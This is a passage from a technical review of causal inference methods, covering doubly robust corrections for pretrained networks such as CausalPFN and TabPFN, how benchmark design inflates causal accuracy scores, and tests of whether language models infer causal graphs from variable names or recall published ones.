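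In the kidney stone data, this correction recovers the correct adjusted rates even when the outcome model ignores stone size, the confounder. Such a model predicts the pooled success rates, 78.0% for surgery and 82.6% for PCNL, so G-computation favours PCNL by 4.6 points. But surgery did better than 78.0% on small stones and worse on large ones. Weighting those errors by the inverse probability of treatment raises the surgery rate by 5.3 points, and the same step lowers the PCNL rate by 4.7. The corrected rates are 83.3% for surgery and 77.9% for PCNL.

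Conversely, if the outcome model is right, its errors average out to zero, so a bad treatment model does little harm. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. When both models are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of about 10% leave a bias of roughly 1%.

The one-step posterior correction applies the formula to a whole posterior instead of a single estimate. The program draws one plausible version of μ₀, μ₁ and π, puts it into the formula, and averages over the patients with random weights, which represent the role of chance in who joined the study. It repeats this many times (100 in the experiments), and the distribution of the results is the corrected posterior. CausalPFN doesn't output treatment probabilities, so Melnychuk and colleagues took those from TabPFN.

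They show that the corrected posterior approaches the sampling distribution of the A-IPTW estimator, which means that its intervals have the right coverage in large samples whatever the prior. Besides the usual assumptions about confounding, this needs three conditions:

- The product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. Two errors that each shrink like n^(−1/3) are good enough.
- Prediction errors stay bounded, and the estimated treatment probabilities stay clear of 0 and 1.
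- The fitted functions are not too flexible, or the analyst fits the models on one part of the data and averages over another.

The second condition would be hard to meet in the breast cancer scenario. In one profile, 71 of 72 women had no chemotherapy, so a treated woman with that profile would count 72 times.

Melnychuk and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data with strong confounding (Δ about −0.5). In each run, they recorded the percentile of the posterior at which the true effect fell. They scored each method by how far these percentiles were from an even spread, with 0 for a well-calibrated method and 1 if the true effect always fell at the same extreme. With 500 rows, CausalPFN scored 1.00 alone and about 0.5 with the correction. With 10,000 rows, the corrected version scored 0.97 or above. CausalPFN had trained on at most about 2,000 rows, and TabPFN became worse at estimating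 treatment probabilities near 0 and 1.

A score of 0.5 is a big improvement on 1.00 but still far from good calibration. On 77 benchmark datasets, most of them with weaker confounding, the correction made little difference to CausalPFN's results, as the theory predicts. Melnychuk and colleagues did not try the correction on the two clinical scenarios.

### Supplying the parts of an estimator

The correction already limits the networks to making predictions, while a formula with known properties computes the effect. Mourao and colleagues also tested this division of labour by using TabPFN, which was trained for ordinary prediction, inside the two conventional methods. Their results with 1,000 patients are below, with errors again in percentage points.

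| Method | Pancreatitis: error | Pancreatitis: coverage | Breast cancer: error | Breast cancer: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 3.1 | 54.3% | 2.0 | 67.6% |
| TabPFN, g-computation, one model | 2.6 | 88.1% | 3.6 | 86.4% |
| TabPFN, g-computation, a model per treatment group | 1.2 | 93.7% | 1.1 | 91.5% |
| TabPFN, treatment weighting | 0.3 | 95.2% | 1.6 | 91.1% |
| Logistic regression, treatment weighting | 0.5 | 94.7% | 8.2 | 75.1% |

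TabPFN's treatment weighting had near-perfect coverage in the pancreatitis scenario at all three sample sizes. TabPFN shrank the effect towards zero when g-computation used a single model, but fitting separate models for the treated and untreated removed much of that error. In the breast cancer scenario, CausalPFN's error was not much larger than that of TabPFN's treatment weighting, but its coverage was more than 20 points lower because the bootstrap gave TabPFN intervals about twice as wide. Logistic regression (last row) is not a safe default, since it was excellent for g-computation in the breast cancer scenario but poor for weighting.

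The bootstrap also made TabPFN slow, because it repeats the whole analysis on 599 resampled versions of the data. TabPFN took between 13 minutes and four and a half hours per dataset, while CausalPFN took at most 10 seconds. Mourao and colleagues concluded that neither network was ready for practical use.

Doubly robust estimators have a formula for the standard error, so they don't need the bootstrap. In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (November 2026), Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues used TabPFN and a similar network, Mitra, inside two such estimators, A-IPTW and the closely related TMLE. TabPFN's predictions for 1,200 subjects took about 30 seconds on a laptop.

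The main simulation had four confounders and a numerical outcome. In the simple version, the analyst saw the confounders directly, and ordinary regression was the correct model. In the complex version, the analyst saw only distorted combinations of them. With TMLE and 1,200 subjects, coverage in the complex version was 93% for TabPFN and 94% for Mitra. It was 69% for the best conventional competitor, an ensemble of ten tuned models, and 5% for ordinary regression. Larger samples brought the two PFNs closer to 95% but mostly made the other methods worse, because their bias fell more slowly than their intervals narrowed. In the simple version, the PFNs did about as well as ordinary regression.

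Logistic g-computation may have done well in the clinical scenarios partly because a model without interactions happened to be good enough there. A laboratory that doesn't know what form the confounding in its data takes has reason to prefer a PFN for the predictions.

These networks have a weakness of their own in small samples. With 200 subjects in the simple version, coverage for TabPFN was only 66%. TabPFN had each subject's own treatment in its input while it estimated that subject's probability of treatment, and it seems to have memorized the answer. A treated subject with an estimated probability near 1 gets a weight near 1, like everyone else, so the weighting no longer corrects anything. The cure is cross-fitting, in which the analyst splits the subjects into groups and predicts for each group using only the rows of the others. This raised coverage by 27.5 points. (Memorizing was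 probably harder in the pancreatitis scenario, where hundreds of patients shared 14 profiles.)

Weckstein and colleagues also simulated treatments and outcomes for real pregnancy records, using 80 columns of characteristics and 44 sets of equations. With cross-fitting, TabPFN's average bias was 0.8% of the effect, half that of the next best method. They generated only 50 datasets per set of equations, so the coverage figures from this part are rough. They did not test CausalPFN, and all their outcomes were numerical, so comparing their results with those of Mourao and colleagues does not directly show which of the two uses of a PFN is better. In both studies, too, the analyst received every confounder and no colliders.

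Still, the case for using PFNs as components is much stronger than the case for CausalPFN's direct answer. Much as with TabPFN inside a classical graph search, the older method's guarantee still holds as long as the predictions are accurate. An analyst can also test those predictions by hiding some patients' treatments and outcomes and predicting them, but can't test the effect estimate this way because we never observe the same held-out patient's outcome both with and without treatment.

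Checks on the components can also mislead. Analysts often test a treatment model by checking whether weighting makes the treated and untreated groups similar. In the complex simulation, weighting with ordinary regression balanced the groups on the distorted variables an analyst would see, but the groups still differed on the true confounders and the estimated effect was badly biased.

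## How benchmark scores overstate causal accuracy

CausalPFN ranked first for individual effects on its developers' benchmarks, but it removed only about half of the confounding bias in one of the simulated clinical studies. Both results can be right, because a benchmark score depends partly on how the benchmark's designers produced the correct answers.

### What is real in the standard datasets

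Because real data never show each person's true effect, the usual benchmarks for effect estimation combine real people with simulated answers.

| Benchmark | Real part | Simulated part |
|---|---|---|
| IHDP | Characteristics of 747 premature babies and their families, and which of them received home visits and child care | Each child's outcome with and without the programme |
| ACIC 2016 | Characteristics of participants in an American study of pregnancy and child development | Who gets the treatment, and both outcomes |
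| RealCause-Lalonde | Characteristics of people in a job-training programme and of others from two national surveys, CPS and PSID | Participation and later earnings, from models fitted to the real records |

The IHDP data come from a randomized trial, so the treated and untreated babies were comparable at first. When Jennifer Hill built the benchmark in 2011, she created an imbalance by removing the children of non-white mothers from the treated group. The job-training data also come from a trial. Robert LaLonde used them in 1986 to check whether comparisons with survey respondents would reproduce the trial's result, and often they did not. RealCause replaces the trial's real average effect with a simulated effect for every person. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* that ACIC 2016 and RealCause-Lalonde both assume no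 hidden confounding. IHDP's simulated outcomes also have no hidden confounding, so none of the three benchmarks tests what a model does when a confounder is missing.

The next table gives the results Balazadeh and colleagues published for CausalPFN. The error is the root mean squared error in each person's estimated effect, in dollars for the Lalonde data.

| Benchmark | Datasets | CausalPFN | T-learner | TabPFN |
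|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 100 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 0.95 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Lalonde-CPS | 100 | 8,960 | 9,220 | 9,450 |
| Lalonde-PSID | 100 | 14,400 | 15,160 | 18,700 |

In the main comparison, which did not include TabPFN, CausalPFN ranked first on IHDP and both Lalonde benchmarks but only sixth of twelve methods on ACIC 2016. Its average rank over all 310 datasets was 2.30, against 3.57 for the T-learner. Only ten of those datasets came from ACIC, so CausalPFN's weakest result hardly affects the average. Ranking the methods once per benchmark and weighting the four benchmarks equally narrows the lead considerably, with averages of 2.25 for CausalPFN and 2.75 for the T-learner.

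In their abstract, Balazadeh and colleagues also claim "superior average performance" for CausalPFN on average treatment effects. In the paper's table, the T-learner (average rank 4.31) and treatment weighting (4.41) are slightly ahead of CausalPFN (4.45), though the differences are within the margin of error.

CausalPFN's first place on the PSID data depends on how the competing T-learner was tuned. The T-learner's error was $15,160 after tuning but $13,910 with default settings, which is lower than CausalPFN's. When Stith and colleagues reran both methods on the Lalonde data with their own tuning, the T-learner had the better average rank, 1.40 compared with 1.75 for CausalPFN.

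A method can also rank well despite a large error. On the CPS data, several methods missed the average effect by about 100%, the same error as an estimate of zero, and their error for individuals was around $12,800. CausalPFN's error for individuals was only about 30% lower.

### A prior that resembles the benchmark

Reuter and colleagues attribute CausalPFN's lead on RealCause to "prior alignment", meaning that the simulator used to train CausalPFN works much like the benchmark's. Both simulators draw a yes-or-no treatment from a probability computed by a neural network, generate the outcomes with and without treatment from a shared family of functions, and use nearly the same method to control how much the effect varies between people.

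The CausalPFN paper supports this account, because it describes two steps of the training recipe as inspired by RealCause. One step pulls each person's effect towards the average:

new effect = γ × original effect + (1 − γ) × average effect

With γ = 0.5 and an average effect of 4, original effects of 2 and 6 become 3 and 5. The other step pushes treatment probabilities towards 0 or 1, so that some kinds of people almost always or almost never get the treatment. Balazadeh and colleagues added these steps because effects in their earlier simulations varied too much and treatment groups overlapped more than real ones do. They also excluded every table that shared characteristics or outcomes with the test data. CausalPFN therefore trained on data generated in a similar way to the benchmark's, though not on the benchmark data itself.

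In one of their experiments, extra training on CausalPFN's prior cut TabPFN's error in the average effect from 32% to 17% on Lalonde-CPS and from 60% to 22% on Lalonde-PSID, the only two of the four benchmarks with data generated by RealCause. The error stayed at 21% on IHDP and 3% on ACIC. This pattern fits the alignment explanation, but the extra training may also have taught TabPFN to handle poorly matched groups, which would be useful on real data too.

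Reuter and colleagues then compared the models on 30,000 datasets from their own simulator. Their network did slightly better than CausalPFN where the measured variables were the right ones to adjust for, and much better where they were not. This comparison favoured their network in turn, because it had been trained on that simulator and also received information about the causal graph.

The prior's resemblance to RealCause cannot easily explain CausalPFN's results on IHDP, where the outcomes come from Hill's equations. CausalPFN's error there was 0.58, compared with 5.49 for the network of Reuter and colleagues. CausalPFN is a larger network with a different training history, so some of its advantage may be genuine. The resemblance between prior and benchmark is well documented, but how much it raised the score is still unknown. Retraining CausalPFN without the two borrowed steps and rerunning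 the benchmarks would test this directly.

Jung and colleagues tested whether models keep their ranking when the available information changes. They showed each model several versions of the same simulated group of people. One version included the confounder, while others replaced it with an intermediate variable, an instrument or two noisy measurements of the confounder. The true effects were identical throughout, and each of these versions contained enough information to identify them. The rankings changed substantially between versions, and no pretrained causal network led in all of them. TabPFN combined with the right formula for each version was competitive with the causal networks and beat several. Some of the networks had not been trained for every version, so the test measures how well they generalize beyond their training. Ranking first on IHDP or Lalonde is weak evidence of how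 well a model will do with an instrument.

### When variance gives away the causal order

Benchmarks for causal discovery usually simulate both the causal graph and the data. The correct answers are therefore known with certainty, but the simulated data can contain clues to them that real data lack.

In a causal chain where X₁ is noise, X₂ = X₁ + noise and X₃ = X₂ + noise, with new noise of variance 1 each time, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. A program can therefore recover the causal order by sorting the variables by variance, without examining any relationship between them.

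In 2021, Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald named this pattern varsortability. Varsortability is roughly the share of cause-effect pairs, direct or indirect, in which the effect has the larger variance. A value of 1 means sorting by variance gives the right causal order, and 0.5 means variance doesn't help. The three researchers found high values in the simulations developers commonly used. A simple baseline did about as well as leading algorithms that learn a graph by gradient descent. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on the earlier ones. When the researchers standardized the data, the gradient-descent algorithms became much less accurate.

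Sorting by variance is valid in this chain because it meets Peters and Bühlmann's condition of equal noise variances. In real data, however, the variance depends on the units. If a laboratory records X₃ in units a thousand times larger, its variance falls from 3 to 0.000003, and the program puts X₃ first.

Standardizing divides each variable by its standard deviation, so every variance becomes 1. It leaves the correlations unchanged, and an algorithm can also use those to guess the causal order. When each variable is regressed on all the others, R² is the share of its variance that the regression explains. In 2023, Reisach and colleagues found that R² tends to rise along the causal order in many simulations, a pattern they called R²-sortability. Standardizing doesn't remove this pattern, because R² doesn't depend on the variables' units.

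| Variable | Variance | Variance after standardizing | R² | R² if each variable is standardized as it is generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₂ | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| X₃ | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Sorting by R² correctly puts X₁ first but swaps X₂ and X₃, because X₃ has no effects that would help to predict it. R² is a better guide to causal order in longer chains. With ten variables built in the same way, sorting by R² puts 40 of the 45 pairs in the right order, with four wrong and one tied.

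The last column shows a remedy, which is for the simulator to standardize each variable before using it to compute the next. The R² values in this chain are then the same read forwards or backwards, so they no longer reveal the direction. DAG-FM's simulator and the linear Gaussian tests by Reuter and colleagues both do this. The CSIvA experiments had only two variables, so both R² values equal the squared correlation and ordinary standardizing was enough.

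A pretrained network can learn either clue if its training simulations contain it, and its developers may not notice. Running both sorting baselines on the same test data is a useful check and takes little compute. If a baseline scores close to the network, the network's score is poor evidence of causal discovery.

### Few true graphs, many attempts

Real data with a trusted causal graph are scarce, so developers reuse the same few datasets. The best known comes from a protein network that Karen Sachs and colleagues measured in human immune cells in 2005. On these data, DAG-FM only matched an algorithm from 2014.

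The reference graph for this network is disputed. Some papers use a version with 17 arrows and others use one with 20. An algorithm that predicts 12 arrows, eight of which are right in both versions, would have an F1 of 0.55 on the smaller graph and 0.50 on the larger. Neither version can represent the feedback loops that biologists expect in cell signalling. Papers also differ in whether they use only undisturbed cells or pool them with cells exposed to various drugs.

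Developers can easily overfit such a small test by choosing the model that scores best on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 priors, and each resulting model has a 40% chance of finding each of the 20 arrows. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 models will find about 12 arrows, or 60%. If the developer reports only that model, its score will be accurate for this test, but the model should find only about 40% of the arrows in a new protein network.

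Some algorithms are known to overfit benchmarks. Those tested by Reisach and colleagues lost much of their accuracy when only the scale of the data changed. Some developers have also fitted their simulators to known tests. Lopez-Paz and colleagues tuned theirs to resemble the real pairs they were about to classify, and CausalPFN borrowed from the RealCause benchmark in designing its simulator. Nobody has measured how much lower these two methods would score on new problems.

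Developers may be choosing priors for their high scores on the Sachs network or on Lalonde, but this is only a suspicion. Papers rarely state how many priors the developers tried. DAG-FM ties with a much older algorithm, which suggests that any overfitting to the Sachs network has gained developers little. Developers could settle the question by fixing the prior in advance and testing it once on data they had never used.

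### Real experiments with known answers

In a randomized trial, the treatment's true effect on anything that happened before it is zero. Jung and colleagues used this known answer to test methods on an HIV trial, with patients' immune-cell counts from before treatment as the outcome. They did the same with two experiments on bonuses for unemployed people who found work, using earnings from before the experiments. The most accurate method varied between datasets.

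A model can pass this test by always predicting no effect. Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank the Lalonde effect almost to zero, and doing the same here would help them pass. Randomization also removes the confounding that makes observational data hard to analyze. The test can expose a model that predicts effects where none exist, but it would work best alongside a trial with a known nonzero effect.

Marketing trials allow a test with real outcomes. Balazadeh and colleagues ranked customers by their predicted response to an advertisement and checked whether the highest-ranked customers responded more. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1. Over six tasks, CausalPFN averaged 0.952 and the X-learner, a conventional method, averaged 0.944. CausalPFN did worse on the full tables, some with about a million rows, than on samples of 50,000. These trials were also randomized,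 and the score depends mainly on the order of the customers, so a model can do well even if it overestimates every effect.

Causal graphs can be known with more certainty for physical devices than for biological systems. In 2025, Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann published two computer-controlled "causal chambers", a wind tunnel and the light tunnel used in earlier tests. In the light tunnel, a lamp shines through two rotating polarizers onto sensors. The builders know the physics, and they can confirm an arrow in the graph by changing one control and checking which sensors respond.

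DAG-FM did almost as well in the light tunnel as on data from its own prior, but the hybrid of TabPFN and a classical search made more errors there than PC, which it had easily beaten on simulated graphs. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) tested GRaSP, a recent classical algorithm, on light measurements from the chambers. GRaSP returned a graph outside the equivalence class of the known one in every setting, though one missing arrow is enough to fail this test.

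The chambers leave out much of what makes observational science difficult. Their instruments are accurate and the experimenter controls the inputs, whereas in medical data, doctors choose treatments because patients are ill. Researchers can imitate a hidden confounder by deleting the data column for an input that affects two sensors, but the kind of feedback found in cells is harder to reproduce.

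Gene experiments come closer to the problems scientists want to solve. To test a prediction that gene A affects gene B, a laboratory can turn down A and measure B. CausalBench, a benchmark introduced by Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues in 2022, does this with more than 200,000 measurements of single cells in which researchers had turned down a gene. Algorithms that received interventional data did no better than those that used only undisturbed cells. On simulated data, by contrast, interventions usually help a great deal, as they did for CSIvA. CausalBench has no reference graph, and it can't easily separate direct effects from indirect ones. If A affects B only through a third gene, C, the data will still appear to support a direct effect of A on B.

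In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested five models pretrained on gene activity, and two other neural networks, on gene perturbations that were not in their training data. None predicted the results better than simple baselines, one of which predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding up the effects of changing each one alone. These networks were not trained on simulated causal models, so the result does not apply directly to AVICI, but it is a reason to test whether AVICI's success on simulated gene data holds on real data.

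### Checks without a known graph

Most scientists who want a causal graph have no reference graph to compare it with. They can instead test for self-compatibility, a method Philipp Faller and colleagues proposed in 2024, by running the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checking for contradictions. If one subset gives the result that X causes Y and another that Y causes X, at least one result is wrong. This check suits pretrained networks because they need only one quick pass per subset.

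Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however. A program that sorts variables by variance puts each pair in the same order in every subset, even when that order is wrong. Orchard and colleagues also note that self-compatibility does not directly provide a valid statistical test.

Their own method does, and it can work with a single unusual event. It relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. The outlier score of a value x is

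S(x) = −log(probability of a value at least as extreme as x)

Suppose a fault hits a computer system, and the proposed graph contains an arrow from X to Y. Values as extreme as X's normally occur one time in ten (S = 2.3), and values as extreme as Y's occur one time in 10,000 (S = 9.2). If X caused Y in the usual way and the fault did not start at Y, an increase in S this large from X to Y would typically have a probability of at most e^(−6.9), or about 0.001. Even with 19 variables in which the fault did not start, the chance of at least one such increase is below 2%, so an analyst could reject the graph at the usual 5% level.

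This simple version assumes that no two variables in the graph are connected by more than one route. A more general version also uses the values of each variable's direct causes, but must estimate how the variable normally depends on them. Both versions need ordinary data to establish what is normal. The analyst must also know where the fault started, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have started.

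Orchard and colleagues rejected simulated graphs with 20 variables less often when more of the graph was correct. They then tested a map of dependencies between a cloud application's services, which engineers sometimes reverse and use as a causal graph. Under heavy traffic, the tests rejected this graph for almost every fault, although a separate test found it better than random. For the causal chambers, the tests rejected the known graph no more often than expected by chance.

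The method leaves many possible mistakes untested. A graph with all the true arrows plus some extra ones in the same causal order would pass the general version, because the extra causes do not change the prediction for any variable. The stated error rate also assumes that the analyst did not choose the test event for being extreme, a choice that may be hard to avoid in practice. Orchard and colleagues tested graphs from engineers and simulations, but a scientist could apply the same test to a graph from DAG-FM or AVICI, and a rejection would be good evidence of a mistake in the graph.

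## Language models that name causes from variable names

The pretrained networks described so far receive columns of numbers and ignore the headings. A language model can draw a causal graph from the headings alone.

In the simplest procedure, researchers ask the model about each pair of variables, whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. Eleven variables make 55 pairs. A breadth-first search needs fewer questions. Researchers ask which variables have no causes in the list, then what each of those affects, and continue until they have covered every variable. Newer models can also return a whole graph from one prompt. The answers vary between runs, so researchers often ask several times and keep the majority answer.

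Other methods combine the model's answers with a statistical algorithm. The answers can direct lines that the algorithm left undirected, prevent it from removing certain arrows, or serve as a first draft for statistical tests to check.

### What the names add

Variable names can reveal the direction of causation where observational data do not, as with altitude and temperature in the Gaussian example. A language model is also trained on far more of the scientific literature than any one scientist has read.

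Mohsin, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, measured how much variable names help a language model infer causal direction. They simulated linear Gaussian data from five well-known networks with meaningful variable names and ran standard discovery algorithms on it. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to direct every line the algorithms had left undirected. Its answers raised the F1 score for arrows by 0.19 on average. Choosing each direction by coin flip also raised the score, by 0.10, presumably because undirected lines don't count as correct. Using the names therefore added about 0.08 beyond random guessing, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.15.

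In a separate test on pairs of variables that were in fact joined by an arrow, the model identified the right direction 89% of the time. Accuracy was 87% without the benchmark's name and 82% when the variables were anonymized. It fell to 55% when the descriptions were shuffled among the variables, so the model was clearly using the content of the descriptions.

With an accuracy of 89% per arrow, the chance of getting ten arrows right is only about 32% if the errors are independent. Mohsin and colleagues found much the same in practice. They started from the complete list of graphs equivalent to the true one and deleted every graph that disagreed with any of the model's majority answers. The true graph remained in only a third of the trials, on average. It always remained when they allowed up to four disagreements, but on two of the three networks this rule deleted nothing.

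### Graphs the models had already seen

The five networks are also old and widely published, so the answers may be in a model's training data. *Asia*, for example, was published in 1988 for teaching and has eight variables, including a visit to Asia, smoking, tuberculosis and lung cancer. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 for such recall by giving it part of a published graph and asking for the rest. The table shows F1 scores for the prompts that revealed the least of each graph. The bottom two rows are for graphs published after the model's training data ended.

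| Graph | Variables | Listing the variables from the graph's name | Listing the arrows from the name and the variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Child | 20 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 37 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19 respiratory | 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nobody could deduce the 37 variables of a medical monitoring network from the word "Alarm", so a model that lists them perfectly must have memorized them. The scores for arrows are weaker evidence of memorization, because a model doing the ordinary task of listing arrows among named variables would get many right from medical knowledge alone. GPT-4 also missed about half of Alarm's arrows, so it had evidently memorized the variables better than the arrows.

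The test is also rather erratic. When Srivastava and colleagues supplied a quarter of Child's variables, the score for naming the rest fell from 1.00 to 0.11. A breadth-first search with a language model found almost half of the arrows in the Alzheimer's graph, even though the score for that graph on this test was zero. A zero therefore doesn't show that a model knows nothing about the variables.

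Asia gives the clearest sign of recall. Its variable "either" records whether the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer, and the published arrows to the X-ray result and to breathlessness run through it. A doctor drawing the graph from scratch would probably connect the diseases to the X-ray directly. Yet in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model given only the variable names reproduced Asia without error. The paper concludes that memorization does not explain its method's success, because errors were high on larger graphs when the model received only names or only descriptions. For example, Child has 25 arrows, and the graph drawn from its names had 27 errors, more than an empty graph would have. This is good evidence against whole-graph recall for Child but not for Asia.

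Model size also matters. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), most of the larger open models could list all seven variables in a version of the Asia network, while most of the smaller ones listed three or fewer.

### Graphs published after training

Srivastava and colleagues propose testing models on graphs too recent to be in their training data. They collected four graphs that experts had drawn for scientific studies. For Alzheimer's disease, five specialists had each drawn a graph, and the final version kept the arrows that at least two had included. Between seven and twelve experts had developed the two COVID-19 graphs in a series of workshops. The fourth graph covers bus delays in Sweden, for which experts had listed some arrows that must exist and others that cannot. When a study's data were unavailable, Srivastava and colleagues simulated data from the experts'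 graph.

The next table gives F1 scores for the model alone, for PC, and for a hybrid in which PC cannot remove any line the model proposed.

| Graph | Arrows | Names only | PC | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 respiratory | 20 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 19 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Swedish buses | 10 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 138 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

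The same breadth-first method scored 0.93 on Asia but about 0.55 on the Alzheimer's graph. Memorization probably explains part of the drop, but the graphs also differ in other ways. Asia's inventors built it from textbook relations, while the Alzheimer's specialists disagreed substantially with one another, so even a sixth specialist might have scored badly. Srivastava and colleagues also tried two models trained after the new graphs came out, and GPT-4-Turbo scored about the same as before. They think the new graphs appear too rarely in training text to be memorized.

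Whatever the cause of the drop, a scientist with a new problem should expect a result closer to 0.55 than to 0.93. The hybrid's results are more encouraging because it beat both of its components on all four graphs.

Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, separate recall of a graph from knowledge of its parts. They generated random graphs and matched them to CauseNet, a large collection of cause-and-effect statements taken from the web. Each arrow is a relation someone has written about, but the combination is new. A breadth-first search with a language model, using variable names and descriptions, scored an F1 of 0.63 on graphs with five variables, 0.44 with ten and 0.36 with fifteen. A version of the PC algorithm, which used only simulated data, stayed at about 0.6 throughout.

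These scores may be slightly too low, because a causal relation can exist without being stated in CauseNet. But a language model that had seen the true graph wrote the descriptions, which inflates the scores.

### What DMCD's probes could detect

*DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the view that good scores come from recall. It describes a system, built at the company Causify AI, in which GPT-5.2 drafts a causal graph from the variables' names and descriptions. The system then runs statistical tests to find pairs of variables whose dependence in the data doesn't match the draft, and GPT-5.2 either revises the draft or keeps it.

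DMCD scored an F1 of 0.75 on measurements from weather stations, against 0.50 for the best conventional algorithm. On data from computer systems, its scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.82, again the highest. On a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, it scored only 0.21, slightly above the PC algorithm at 0.18. KaPatel and colleagues then looked for signs that GPT-5.2 had memorized the reference graphs.

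| Probe | Result | What it could have detected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence from each benchmark's paper | Plausible but wrong | Verbatim memory of that passage |
| Name the paper that used these variables | No correct answer | Memory of where the graph was published |
| Replace the chemical plant's names and descriptions with X₁, X₂ and so on | F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07 | A graph memorized under those labels |
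| Use neutral labels and reworded descriptions for the other datasets | F1 of 0.79 on the weather data and up to 0.88 on the computer data | Dependence on the original wording |

None of these probes would detect a model that had learned the causal arrows and could recognize the variables by their meaning. People can remember that dry air makes plants close their pores, and recognize the fact in other words, without remembering where they read it. Removing every description from the chemical plant example removes both the cues for recall and the material for reasoning, so the score should fall whether the model was recalling or reasoning.

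The probes also lack a positive control. KaPatel and colleagues could have run them on Asia, where other evidence points to recall. If GPT-5.2 had failed to complete a sentence from the 1988 paper but still drawn that paper's graph perfectly, failing the first probe would be weak evidence that the model hadn't memorized a graph. They also didn't try the more direct test of revealing part of a graph and asking the model for the rest.

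The results make word-for-word recall unlikely, and a score of 0.21 on the chemical plant is far too low for a memorized graph. DMCD's success on the computer systems probably comes from real knowledge of how such systems work, which is what a user wants. This supports using DMCD where the relations are already well understood, but it does not show that DMCD can find new ones.

### Deducing causes without names

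Another way to rule out recall is to remove the names and test the reasoning directly. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 puzzles about variables labeled with letters such as A, B and C. Each puzzle lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, sometimes conditional on other variables, and then proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list. For example, suppose A and B are independent, and each correlates with C. If there are no hidden variables, A and B must both cause C, so the claim that A causes C is valid. If instead all three correlate, and A and C become independent given B, the claim that A causes B is invalid, because B could cause both A and C.

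Seventeen language models performed close to chance on a causal inference task. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised the F1 score of a small model, LLaMA-7B, to 92. But the performance of fine-tuned models collapsed when the variables got new names, as *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) recounts. A valid deduction doesn't depend on what the variables are called, so these models must have learned patterns in the wording.

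Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved on this only modestly when asked directly. GPT-4 had an F1 of 29 in 2023. Roy and Parbhoo (2026) report 34 for GLM-5.1, and *CausalEval* (2024) reports a score of 38 for DeepSeek-R1. The same model scored 92 on CLadder, a benchmark that states the causal structure and the probabilities in the question, so the hard part was evidently deducing the structure.

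Prompts that split the task into steps help a great deal. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, led models through the PC algorithm one question at a time. All five models tested improved, and the results held up when the variables were renamed. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, used a similar four-stage procedure with reasoning models and raised F1 by up to a factor of three.

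Roy and Parbhoo raised GLM-5.1's score to 93 with an outer program that keeps a list of candidate graphs, asks the model what would change under various interventions, and updates the probability of each graph. The model answers from the same list of correlations, so no experiment takes place. Their direct-prompting baseline also looks doubtful, because GLM-5.1 answered only 37.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, worse than a coin flip. In their larger test, with up to 24 variables, every correct answer is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%, above the 83% accuracy they report.

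They also offer a proof that models cannot learn this task from examples. Its main illustration is a chain and a common cause that produce the same list of correlations but supposedly need opposite answers. That can't happen in Corr2Cause, because the correct answer depends only on the list and the claim.

The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. Six variables allow about 3.8 million graphs, and a model that can write and run code could check them all. The fragility of the fine-tuned models is a more lasting lesson for scientists, because it shows that a score of 92 can come from wording alone.

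### New findings and contrary data

Knowledge from the literature is least useful for finding causal relations that are not yet known. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) examined the public training text of two open models and found that correct causal statements occurred, on average, 12 times as often as incorrect ones. Such text is a good basis for deciding the direction of well-known causal relations. But if nobody has studied a relation, a model has no statements about it to learn from, and where the literature is wrong, most of the statements will be wrong too. A model trained on medical text from 1980 would probably have named stress and stomach acid as causes of ulcers, rather than the bacterium that researchers identified soon afterwards.

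Data could correct such a mistake only if the method allows it. In the hybrid method of Srivastava and colleagues, a line that the language model proposes stays in the graph even when PC finds the two variables independent, so a false arrow would remain no matter how much data contradicted it. They also tried pruning the finished graph with statistical tests, and accuracy fell. But as they describe it, the procedure first removed the arrows with the smallest p-values, which are the ones the data support most strongly, so the result is not evidence against using data to correct the model.

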